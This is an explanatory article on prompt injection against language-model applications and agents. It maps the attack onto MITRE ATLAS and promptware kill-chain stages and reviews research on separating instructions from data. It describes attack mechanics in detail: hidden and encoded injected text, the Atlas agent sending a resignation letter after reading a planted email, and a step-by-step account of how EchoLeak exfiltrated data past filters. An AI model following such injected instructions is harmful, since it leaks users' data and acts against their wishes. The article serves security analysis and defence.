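# Prompt injection across the stages of an attack: execution, privilege escalation and defence evasion in language-model systems

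## Language-model applications, injected instructions and the stages of an attack

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The attacker puts instructions in text that the software's developer expected the model only to process, such as an email to summarise or a web page to search, and the model follows them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications. Prompt injection kept first place in the latest edition, published on 4 August 2026, despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

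### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own has no mailbox, no browser and no record of who is using it. An application supplies all of that as text. For each response it sends the model one body of text, the context, and apart from what training left in the model, the response depends on little else. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the context as

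$$C = (s, u, d)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions; $u$ is the user's message; and $d$ is data, which may include retrieved documents, web pages, stored memories and the results of earlier operations.

For example, the developer of an email assistant writes a system prompt, $s$, instructing it to summarise mail in two or three sentences and send nothing unless the user asks. The user then asks for a summary of the newest message; this request is $u$. The message is from a stranger selling a piano, and its text is $d$. The application joins $s$, $u$ and $d$, sends them to the model, and shows the user the resulting summary, which says that an upright piano is for sale for 400 euros and that the buyer must collect it.

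The developer intends the model to follow $s$ and $u$ and to treat $d$ purely as content. Damianakis and Psounis summarise similar rankings published by several vendors, in which the developer's instructions carry high authority, the user's message carries less, and web pages, uploaded files and retrieved documents carry none. Training makes a model more likely to respect such a ranking but does not guarantee it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything the model receives "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the word fragments that a model processes.

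The worst outcome with this simple assistant is a bad summary, but an assistant with tools can do more harm. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, for instance to send an email or read a file. To call one, the model outputs a request in an agreed format that names the function and fills in the details, such as the email's recipient, subject and body. The application's ordinary code reads the request, runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. A model that works in this loop, reading each result before choosing its next step, is called an agent.

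Suppose the user asks for a reply to the piano seller that proposes a free afternoon. The agent fetches the message, then looks up the calendar, then drafts the reply. If $r_t$ is the result of the tool call at step $t$, the context at the next step is

$$C_{t+1} = (s, u, d_t + r_t)$$

where the plus sign just means that the new result joins the data already there. During the task $s$ and $u$ stay fixed while $d$ grows, so text by outsiders can come to make up most of what the model reads, and something it reads at the first step can affect every later one. For an agent that operates a web browser, the sources of such text have hardly any limit. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages.

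### What counts as an injection

The seller might now add a sentence to the advertisement asking any software that summarises it to call the price a bargain. If the model follows this instruction in its summary, the seller has carried out a prompt injection. If the model instead describes the sentence as the seller's attempt to influence email software, the attempt has failed, even though the model read the same words.

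Damianakis and Psounis make this precise. The attacker writes a text $x$ and gets it into $u$ or into one of the segments of $d$, having built it so that the model treats it as an instruction with high authority. The model then produces a response $R$ that breaks the rules in $s$ or departs from what the user wanted with $u$. A fixed yes-or-no test, which they call JUDGE, settles whether $R$ achieves the attacker's objective $O$. The attacker is looking for the text with the best chance of passing:

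$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}]$$

$V$ is the model's vocabulary of tokens and $k$ is the length of the text. The probability is needed because a model can respond differently to the same context. For the same reason, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the objective. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about $10^{250}$ possible fifty-token texts, so no defender can list the dangerous ones in advance.

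The definition covers two different situations. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the application, and the injected text sits in $u$, as when a customer persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore its developer's rules. In indirect injection, the text arrives through content that the application reads, as the piano seller's sentence does, so it sits in $d$, and the user is normally the victim. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, point out that the indirect form also scales without further effort from the attacker, since one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses the name only for attacks by a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI.

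The position of text in the prompt usually shows who wrote it, but not always. A website can covertly add text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor may then paste it all into a chatbot. The attacker's words are now in $u$, but the user did not write them and is the one at risk. For defence, this case belongs with indirect injection, and Damianakis and Psounis accordingly put text quoted inside a user's message in the same no-authority tier as web pages.

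### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Because the two definitions use different criteria, an attack can be a jailbreak, an injection or both.

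OpenAI has published a clear case of injection alone. Its automated testing found an attack on the Atlas browser agent, which the company then used to harden the product. The attacker placed an email containing injected instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead. The attack overrode the user's instruction but didn't need to bypass safety training, because any assistant will write a resignation letter on request.

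Damianakis and Psounis give the "grandma" exploit as an example of a jailbreak alone. It wraps a request for forbidden material in a role-play about a grandmother. When someone sends it to a bare model with no system prompt, it has no developer instructions to override, and the context contains only the sender's own instructions.

Prompt injection and jailbreaking combine if the piano seller's email contains a role-play of that sort and the assistant, asked for a summary, produces the forbidden material instead. The text enters through $d$, displaces the user's request and gets past the safety training. Brodt and colleagues describe this as an injection carrying a jailbreak that takes effect on retrieval.

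Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking counts as prompt injection. OWASP's 2025 list treats it as a form of prompt injection, according to Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?*. Willison (2024) objected to people saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is that there is no prompt injection unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Willison argues that developers who confuse the two tend to conclude that the problem is a chatbot embarrassing its vendor, and so no concern of theirs. But prompt injection can harm a developer's own customers, for example when an email assistant forwards their private mail to a stranger.

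### Where the attack came from

Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection", according to Wikipedia. Riley Goodside gave the first public examples on 11 September 2022, using OpenAI's GPT-3 model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an order to output a fixed phrase instead, and GPT-3 output the phrase. Goodside then added a warning to the translation instructions that the text might contain tricks and must not interrupt the work, but GPT-3 output the phrase again.

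A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack after SQL injection, a weakness in programs that query databases. Such a program may build its query by pasting a username into a command, so an attacker who types a piece of command instead of a name can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but injections still worked on an OpenAI model that already accepted instructions and input in separate fields. In April 2023 Willison added a note to the post saying that such a fix looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on existing designs.

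Within the week, people were using the attack outside research. On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and members of the public soon got it to recite its own instructions and threaten to overthrow the president. These were direct injections because the people who wrote the posts were also the bot's users.

The indirect form followed in February 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could steer a model without typing into the application, by placing instructions in content the application would fetch. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat ran in a sidebar and could read the page the user had open, so instructions on that page could steer the model even when they were invisible to the user. The researchers also demonstrated attacks on code-completion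 software and on test applications of their own. They described email assistants as a likely target, since an assistant that reads mail, looks up personal data and sends replies could receive an attacker's instructions by email and send the data back. These qualitative demonstrations showed that indirect injection was possible but did not establish how often it would succeed.

### Execution, privilege escalation and defence evasion

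Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. That comparison introduces the vocabulary of ordinary computer security, where analysts divide an attack into stages. The best-known scheme is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit organisation MITRE. In ATT&CK, a tactic is the attacker's aim at a given point, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. The current catalogue for company networks has fifteen tactics, from gathering information beforehand to doing damage at the end.

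In ordinary computing, execution means that the attacker's code runs on the victim's system (MITRE gives the example of a script started through a remote-access tool). With a language model, the attacker may not need to supply any code. Suppose the piano seller's email asks for a copy of the user's calendar. Execution takes place when the agent turns that request into tool calls and the application runs them, using its own legitimate functions for reading the calendar and sending mail. If one of the agent's tools runs system commands, the request can also lead to execution in the traditional sense. Brodt and colleagues note that this is less predictable than older injection attacks, because a model may follow an injected instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next, whereas a database responds to an injected command the same way every time.

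Privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions. Intruders often enter a network through an account that can do very little, MITRE observes, and need more than that to reach their objective. The classic prize is an administrator's account, but access to one particular system, or permission to perform one function, also counts. That modest version is the relevant one for the email assistant. The seller has a single permission, which everybody has: to send mail to the user's address. The assistant can read the whole mailbox and write in the user's name. Whenever it does either of these things on the seller's instructions, the seller has obtained the use of a permission without stealing a password or finding a bug. (Brodt and colleagues apply the term to jailbreaking instead, treating the model's trained refusals as the boundary that the attacker crosses.)

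Defence evasion covers whatever an attacker does to avoid detection or blocking. ATT&CK had a single tactic of that name until a release on 28 April 2026 split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Stealth means blending in while leaving the defences intact, for example by giving a malicious file the name of a system component. Defense Impairment means interfering with the defences themselves, as in MITRE's description of intruders altering a firewall's rules. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a sister catalogue for AI systems, keeps the older, broader term. It suits language models well enough, because an injected text may have to get past the user, a filter and the model itself. Attackers have matched the text's colour to the background so that users don't notice it, and encoded it so that filters don't catch it on the way in. They also have a reason to make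 it resemble a routine request, since the model might recognise it as an attack.

In a conventional intrusion, attackers tend to need a separate tool for each of these aims: a script to run, an exploit that yields administrator rights, and a way to disguise the script. Defenders can set a separate obstacle against each. One paragraph in the piano seller's email could achieve all three aims by getting the assistant to forward a document under the user's own permissions and leave the forwarding out of its summary. A filter that misses the paragraph therefore fails at every stage. But an assistant that cannot send mail cannot forward the document, even if the paragraph deceives it.

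OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk but thinks prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reached a similar view. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that holds authority on someone's behalf and that others can trick into misusing it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Whether that advice is right depends on how a single technique can serve several stages of an attack, and on which stages a defender can still block once the injected text has reached the model.

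## Where security frameworks place prompt injection

Security teams use catalogues of attack techniques to check which parts of an attack their defences cover, so where a catalogue places prompt injection affects how they defend against it. If it is listed only as a way into a system, a team may conclude that filtering incoming text is enough, while a listing under execution gives them more reason to examine what the model can do. Placement differs between published catalogues, and MITRE has changed where prompt injection sits in its own catalogue, ATLAS.

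### The ATLAS entry for prompt injection

MITRE's ATLAS gives each technique a number, a description and links to the tactics it serves. Prompt injection is AML.T0051. MITRE describes it as a possible way into the model that gives the attacker a foothold for other steps. Attackers may also design an injection to bypass the model's defences or issue privileged commands, and the injection's effects can last for a whole session.

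The entry covers direct and indirect injection. In late 2025 MITRE added a third form, "triggered", for injections that a user's action or an event in the victim's system sets off. For instance, if the email assistant started work automatically whenever a message arrived, the arrival of the piano seller's email would trigger the instruction inside it.

A technique with that description could fit under four or five tactics, but MITRE's data for July 2026 link it to Execution alone. Guides to ATLAS differ because MITRE moved the entry. Resilient Cyber's *Navigating AI Risks with ATLAS* lists prompt injection under Initial Access, while Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025), a Japanese guide to the April 2025 version, lists it under Execution. A public mirror of MITRE's data, dated 25 November 2024, links AML.T0051 to four tactics, none of them Execution. MITRE had made the change by April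 2025.

| ATLAS entry | Tactics in the older copy | Tactics in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Initial Access, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Execution |
| Agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Execution, Privilege Escalation | Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement |
| Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion | Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion |
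| Prompt obfuscation (AML.T0068) | No entry | Defense Evasion |
| Prompt infiltration via public-facing application (AML.T0093) | No entry | Initial Access, Persistence |

MITRE hardly changed the description of AML.T0051 when it changed the links, so the description still reads like an entry for initial access. Newer entries now cover parts of what AML.T0051 used to cover. AML.T0093 covers placing the injected text where the application will read it, and AML.T0068 covers hiding that text. This leaves AML.T0051 to cover only the step when the model acts on the injected text.

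MITRE's case study of MathGPT lists parts of one attack under different tactics. MathGPT was a web application that had GPT-3 write Python code for users' maths problems and then ran the code. A user who suspected this tested it with injected instructions, which MITRE records as prompt injection, under Execution. MITRE records the discovery that injection offered a way into the application as AML.T0093, under Initial Access. Execution appears again when the application runs code the user chose, which exposed the application's key for GPT-3. Since Execution comes before Initial Access in this record, the tactics evidently label an attacker's aims rather than a fixed order of steps.

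The new placement does not fit neatly with MITRE's own definition of Execution as the running of the attacker's code. The MathGPT case meets that definition literally, but the piano seller's email meets it only if a sentence that a model follows counts as code.

### Jailbreaking, tool invocation and obfuscation

MITRE links jailbreaking to two tactics because getting past a model's safety training can serve two aims. An attacker may want text that the model would otherwise withhold, such as harmful content or details of its own configuration. MITRE classes this as Defense Evasion because it evades the model's guardrails. An attacker may instead want the model to call tools or act on the attacker's behalf, which MITRE classes as Privilege Escalation.

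MITRE has also broadened its definition of a jailbreak. The older copy of the ATLAS data defined a jailbreak as the result of a carefully crafted prompt injection. The current definition includes changes to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, which an attacker with access can edit without using a prompt. This brings ATLAS closer to the position of Damianakis and Psounis, who treat neither jailbreaking nor prompt injection as a subset of the other.

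Until late 2025, the entry for agent tool invocation was called "LLM Plugin Compromise". The new name is better because the attacker uses access to an agent to call tools the agent already has, and doesn't have to compromise a plugin. MITRE notes that this can increase the attacker's privileges, and that some agents have tools which even their own users cannot reach directly. When the email assistant forwards a document on the piano seller's instructions, the forwarding falls under this entry. The "privileged commands" in the description of AML.T0051 therefore count as Privilege Escalation only through this entry or the one for jailbreaking.

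Prompt obfuscation, the hiding or disguising of injected text, is linked only to Defense Evasion. Here too, the entry is broader than its tactic, because MITRE defines Defense Evasion in terms of avoiding AI-enabled security software, while the entry also includes hiding text from people.

An analyst would need the entries for infiltration, injection and tool invocation to describe the seller's email fully, plus the entry for obfuscation if the seller hid the text. Someone who looks up only AML.T0051 will see it listed under Execution and may miss the other entries.

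### The promptware kill chain

In 2011 the defence company Lockheed Martin published the "cyber kill chain", which models a network intrusion as a sequence of steps. Brodt and colleagues adapt the idea to what they call promptware, meaning text, images or audio that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious activity. They exclude conventional software exploits, such as those that corrupt a program's memory, even when the target is an AI application. Their chain has seven stages. For each of 36 incidents and studies dated February 2023 to January 2026, they mark which stages it reached.

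| Stage | What happens | Attacks that reached it, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its limits | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text has the model look for useful files, tools and data | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives for later use, in memory or in stored documents | 17 |
| Command and control | The application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
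| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data | 36 |

In a prompt injection attack, reconnaissance follows entry, whereas in a conventional intrusion the attacker does it first. The order changes because injected text can make the model report on an environment the attacker has never seen. This step is optional, since an attacker who has studied a particular product can write the later steps in advance.

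Brodt and colleagues' chain has no separate stage for evasion. They discuss it under the stages where it occurs, so hiding text from users and input filters falls under initial access. The chain has no execution stage either. Tool calls appear wherever the attack needs them, so what ATLAS now calls Execution, when the model acts on the injected text, has no single place in the chain. Both schemes include privilege escalation, but Brodt and colleagues use the term to mean jailbreaking. They accept that an attacker can often skip it, because initial access may be enough if the model would follow the injected instructions anyway.

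#### How many stages the attacks reached

In its abstract, the paper reports at least 21 attacks that reached four or more stages, but its introduction gives at least 15, which is the subtotal for 2025 and January 2026. The incident table lists 22 such attacks, of which 13 reached four stages, nine reached five and none reached six.

The count of 22 attacks that reach four stages depends heavily on the column for privilege escalation. Of its 33 entries, two list a role-play jailbreak and ten record only that the injected text overrode existing instructions. Brodt and colleagues treat such overriding as an early form of jailbreaking. But overriding instructions is also what makes a text an injection, so those ten attacks are arguably credited with two stages for one event. The count falls to 17 without those ten entries and to nine without the whole column.

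Brodt and colleagues also read the table as showing that attacks grew over time from two or three stages to four or five. None of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 after that. The first increase rests on only three cases from 2023, and the second is modest. The table is also a selection of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, who have reasons to make each attack more elaborate than the last. (MITRE is similarly cautious, grading direct injection as "realized" but indirect injection only as "demonstrated".) The table is therefore good evidence that attacks with several stages work against real products, but it gives little indication of how common they are.

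### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a person's work email, files and chats. An outsider could extract internal data by sending one email, even if the recipient never opened it or clicked on anything. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025.

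The attack began when the email reached the mailbox. Its instructions were worded as if for the human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected text let them through. ATLAS classifies these steps as Initial Access and Defense Evasion, while the kill chain places both under initial access.

Nothing more happened until the recipient asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the user's data for relevant passages and adds them to the context before the model answers. The search put the outsider's email in the same context as internal documents. Brodt and colleagues classify the time the email lay dormant in the mailbox as persistence, and the automatic mixing of retrieved material as privilege escalation.

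The model then followed the instructions in the email. It picked out sensitive information from its context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. By MITRE's definitions, following the instructions is Execution, and gathering the internal data is Collection, a separate tactic. In the kill chain, the attacker is already at the last stage, actions on objective.

Finally, the recipient's browser tried to load the image, and the request carried the data out of the company in the image's address. Copilot's filter for outgoing links missed the form of link the attacker used. The browser was also limited to an approved list of sites, but the request went through a Microsoft service on that list. In ATLAS, this step would count as Exfiltration and, for the second time, Defense Evasion, while the kill chain has no further stage for it.

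Both schemes classify the start and end of this attack well but have trouble with the middle. Copilot used the recipient's access to internal data on an outsider's instructions, which is privilege escalation in the ordinary sense. ATLAS offers agent tool invocation for such cases, but here the model wrote an answer and the browser, rather than a tool call by the model, sent the data out. Brodt and colleagues record an escalation, but they place it at retrieval, and it doesn't match their own definition because the attack didn't require a jailbreak, since summarising internal documents is Copilot's normal work.

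The exercise is useful to a defender because it separates the last step from the others. By the time the browser requested the image, the incoming filter had failed and the model had followed the attacker's instructions, but the data would still have stayed inside the company if the browser had blocked the image.

### OWASP and NIST

Classifications that do not use stages avoid the problem of the middle step. OWASP lists prompt injection as a single risk, LLM01, whatever the attacker does with it. EchoLeak and a chatbot that recites its system prompt would both fall under LLM01. OWASP also keeps a separate list of threats to agents.

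The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its 2025 edition groups attacks on generative models largely by what the attacker wants to damage, such as a system's availability, its integrity or the privacy of its data. In this taxonomy, EchoLeak would be an indirect injection that compromises privacy.

According to Damianakis and Psounis, the schemes of NIST, MITRE and OWASP share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. They also count more than a dozen academic taxonomies with incompatible organising principles. This inconsistency makes figures from different reports hard to combine, because "prompt injection" may refer to different events in each. It matters less to a team protecting a single system, which can use OWASP's entry to decide that the problem deserves attention, NIST's categories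 to identify what is at stake, and a scheme with stages to work out where an attack could be stopped.

### Whether "malware" and "kill chain" are the right words

The vocabulary of promptware arguably suggests more order than these attacks have. "Kill chain" implies that the attacker must complete each stage before starting the next. But of the 36 attacks in the incident table, one included reconnaissance and two included command and control. Brodt and colleagues themselves identify only a few firm dependencies. Every attack has to get its text into the context, and command and control needs persistence, because an attacker cannot keep directing an application that forgets the instructions. An attack can skip most of the other stages.

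Brodt and colleagues anticipate the objection, writing that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and that the chain is "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". This is a good defence of the list of stages, because the list reveals gaps that someone who pictures prompt injection as a single event at the model's input has no reason to look for. When they sorted published defences by stage, they found none against reconnaissance and only three each against command and control and lateral movement, while initial access and privilege escalation had received much more attention.

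The answer gives less support to the paper's larger claim that prompt injection has evolved into a multistep way of delivering malware. Part of the evidence for that claim is a count of stages, and if stages can merge, the count depends on who divides up the attack. The table lists four stages for EchoLeak, but there are three if privilege escalation requires an actual jailbreak, and two if an email waiting in a mailbox also doesn't count as a separate stage from its arrival.

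"Malware" also suits some of the incidents better than others. In demonstrations against Anthropic's computer-use agent and the coding agent Devin, injected text led each agent to run code that installed ordinary remote-control software. After that, the attacker no longer needed the language model, and the victim had a conventional infection of the kind security products look for. EchoLeak installed nothing, and its visible traces were an email that looked like ordinary correspondence and a request for an image.

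## Why models obey instructions found in data, and the known families of injected text

In EchoLeak, Copilot followed instructions in a stranger's email while answering a question from its user. The model did this without malfunctioning, because it was trained to carry out requests and nothing in its design separated the email from the text it was supposed to obey.

### How three texts become one sequence

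The three parts of the context $C = (s, u, d)$ are separate only inside the application. Ordinary software joins them and splits the result into tokens, each represented by a number. The model converts each number into a list of values, typically using the same lookup table regardless of who wrote the text, and passes all the lists through the same layers of calculation. Each position in the sequence can draw on the positions before it. A sentence in the piano seller's email can therefore affect the response through the same calculations as the developer's rules.

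Applications mark the source of each part of the context with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and the output of tools. A tool tag is meant to mark text that the model should use but never obey. But the tags are themselves tokens in the sequence. An ordinary program could use such a label to control which code runs, but in a language model the label only makes some responses more likely and others less, as a result of training.

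Most of that training rewards following instructions. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness partly to how developers build chatbots, which have to accept instructions from both the system prompt and the user. The model learns that text worded as a request usually calls for action. Training it to rank instructions by source (the instruction hierarchy) changes how likely it is to act on such text but doesn't add a barrier that would stop it.

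A model can obey instructions found in data even when no attacker is involved. Zverev and colleagues set up Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, as a simulated email client and told it to summarise messages and never act on requests inside them. One message, about a team-building event, asked for confirmation of receipt. The request was harmless and clearly addressed to the human recipient, but Phi-3 called the function for sending email and confirmed.

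### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues wanted to measure this failure without relying on attacks. They treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data, which returns a probability distribution over responses. They take a task $s$, some data $d$ and a short unrelated request $x$, the probe. They then place the probe once in the data and once in the instructions, and compare what the model does:

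$$\text{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\Big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\Big]$$

$D$ measures how much two distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that obeyed instructions only in their proper place would score high, while one that concatenated its two inputs would score zero, because it would receive the same text in both placements.

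Nobody can compute this score exactly, because the set of possible responses is too large. Zverev and colleagues estimate it with probes that have a one-word answer, called a witness, that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one example the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks for the name for a group of crows. If the word "murder" turns up in the response, the model has answered the probe. The estimate is

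$$\widehat{\text{sep}}(g) = \frac{\text{probes answered in the instructions but not in the data}}{\text{probes answered in the instructions}}$$

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instructions, and still answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data. It leaves the other 20 unanswered, so its score is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The share it answers in the instructions, 80% here, is a rough measure of usefulness.

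The test set, SEP, has 9,160 items. Zverev and colleagues ran nine models on it, first unmodified and then with the best of several prompts telling the model which part of the input to obey. They then tested the seven models with downloadable weights after further training. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Model | Separation, unaided | Separation, best prompt | Separation, further training | Usefulness, unaided | Usefulness, further training |
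|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | Not tested | 83.3 | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 | 89.5 | Not tested | 79.2 | Not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 | 92.4 | 95.0 | 36.7 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 | 30.8 | 97.0 | 84.8 | 69.2 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |

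Larger models were not better at separating instructions from data. GPT-4 scored below GPT-3.5 when unaided, possibly because a more capable model can do the task and answer the probe in the same response. Further training raised separation above 90% in every open model, but it usually made performance much worse. After this training, Llama-2 answered only about one in six of the probes it should have answered.

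GPT-4 with a good prompt seems to be an exception because both its scores rose, though Zverev and colleagues warn that using GPT-4 to write much of the test set may have helped it. It also still answered hundreds of probes that it had been explicitly told only to process. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date. The test also measures only accidental failures, because the probes are harmless questions not written to mislead. An attacker can choose the wording and try again, so even a model that scored 95% would have little protection.

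In newer work, Ye and colleagues looked at how models represent roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the values the model computed for each token. Because only the tags differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, processed by OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's words. In that last case, it gave the same passages only a 2% probability of being user text. The classifier's results depended on the style of the writing, and the tags had almost no effect.

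Only the application controls the tags, but anyone can write in the style of a user's request. Ye and colleagues call the result role confusion, and they found that it predicts whether an attack will work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier detected the least confusion to 70% where it detected the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested the effect of style by rewriting injected texts that imitated a model's reasoning. Keeping the argument but removing the imitated style cut the texts' success rate from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may have changed more than style, but the drop is large enough that style probably matters.

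*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal values for text from the instructions with those for text from the user in one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It uses a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance is about 0.61 at the start, peaks at about 0.91 in layer 8 and then declines through to the last layer. This suggests that the model partly separates the two sources early on and loses some of that separation before it produces output. The decline doesn't prove that the information is gone, though, since the late layers may just be used mainly to choose the next word.

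### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

With a parameterised query, the database fixes the command's structure before it handles the outsider's text, so it treats that text as a value rather than as code. Processors offer a similar protection by marking regions of memory as non-executable, which every major operating system has supported for more than 20 years.

Separating data from commands protects a database because the database can process a username without interpreting its meaning. An email assistant has to interpret a piano advertisement to summarise it, and the same computation picks up any instructions in the text. Putting the advertisement in a separate field identifies its source, but the model still interprets it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings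 as good engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

The comparison with SQL injection can therefore mislead people who know web security well. David C, in the December 2025 NCSC post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calls the comparison dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection has an equivalent remedy. He says that SQL injection, which is nearly 30 years old, peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them, and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to safer defaults. He fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks as companies build language models into most of their applications.

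### Whether a complete fix is possible

The NCSC and OpenAI both concluded in December 2025 that defenders can only contain prompt injection, but for different reasons. David C, writing for the NCSC, argues that a language model only predicts the next token and does not itself distinguish instructions from data. Detecting attacks, training models to favour instructions over data and marking the data all try to add that distinction. He concludes that there may never be a complete fix, which is a judgement about likelihood rather than a proof.

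OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and social engineering, and says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". This is arguably the more pessimistic of the two comparisons. People can easily tell a letter from an employer's order, but they still fall for scams. If the comparison holds, a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be deceived.

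Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that if an agent cannot check the details it is given, no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always supply a false detail that would make the action appropriate if it were true. For example, an employee's email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The approval is a statement of fact, and the right response depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignores all such statements will refuse genuine refunds, but if it believes them, it will pay false ones.

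Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian call this argument informal. They also report an experiment in which the user asked only for a summary of some emails. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54% of cases when an email contained a false claim that the assistant had prior authorisation, and in 50% when it did not. They read this as a failure to respect the limits of what the user delegated. It could equally be the old failure to separate instructions from data, because the emails without the false claim could also invite a reply.

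There is also a mathematical result about one kind of defence. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper, a program that rewrites each prompt $p$ as $D(p)$ before the model sees it. The wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites, which makes $D$ continuous. Now take a series of safe prompts $p_1, p_2, \dots$ that come ever closer to a prompt $b$ lying exactly on the limit of acceptable behaviour. Then

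$$D(b) = \lim_{n \to \infty} D(p_n) = \lim_{n \to \infty} p_n = b$$

so the wrapper passes $b$ through untouched. Under further conditions, a whole region of prompts beyond the limit stays unsafe as well. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt outright, and many real filters do exactly that.

One argument against the pessimists is that David C's premise describes current models and may not hold for future ones. Engineers have removed the same confusion of code and data from databases and memory by redesigning them. Zverev and colleagues expect that a true solution will need something similar, such as a new architecture, and note that experiments can never prove a fix impossible. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture and measures it with the SEP score. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*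 lists other candidates, including blocks of context that the model can read but not execute, attention that accounts for where text came from, and an external program that decides which content may authorise an action. The negative results do not rule out such designs, because *The Defense Trilemma* is about wrappers, the inseparability argument is about models that use the same embeddings for instructions and data, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian assume an agent that cannot verify what it reads.

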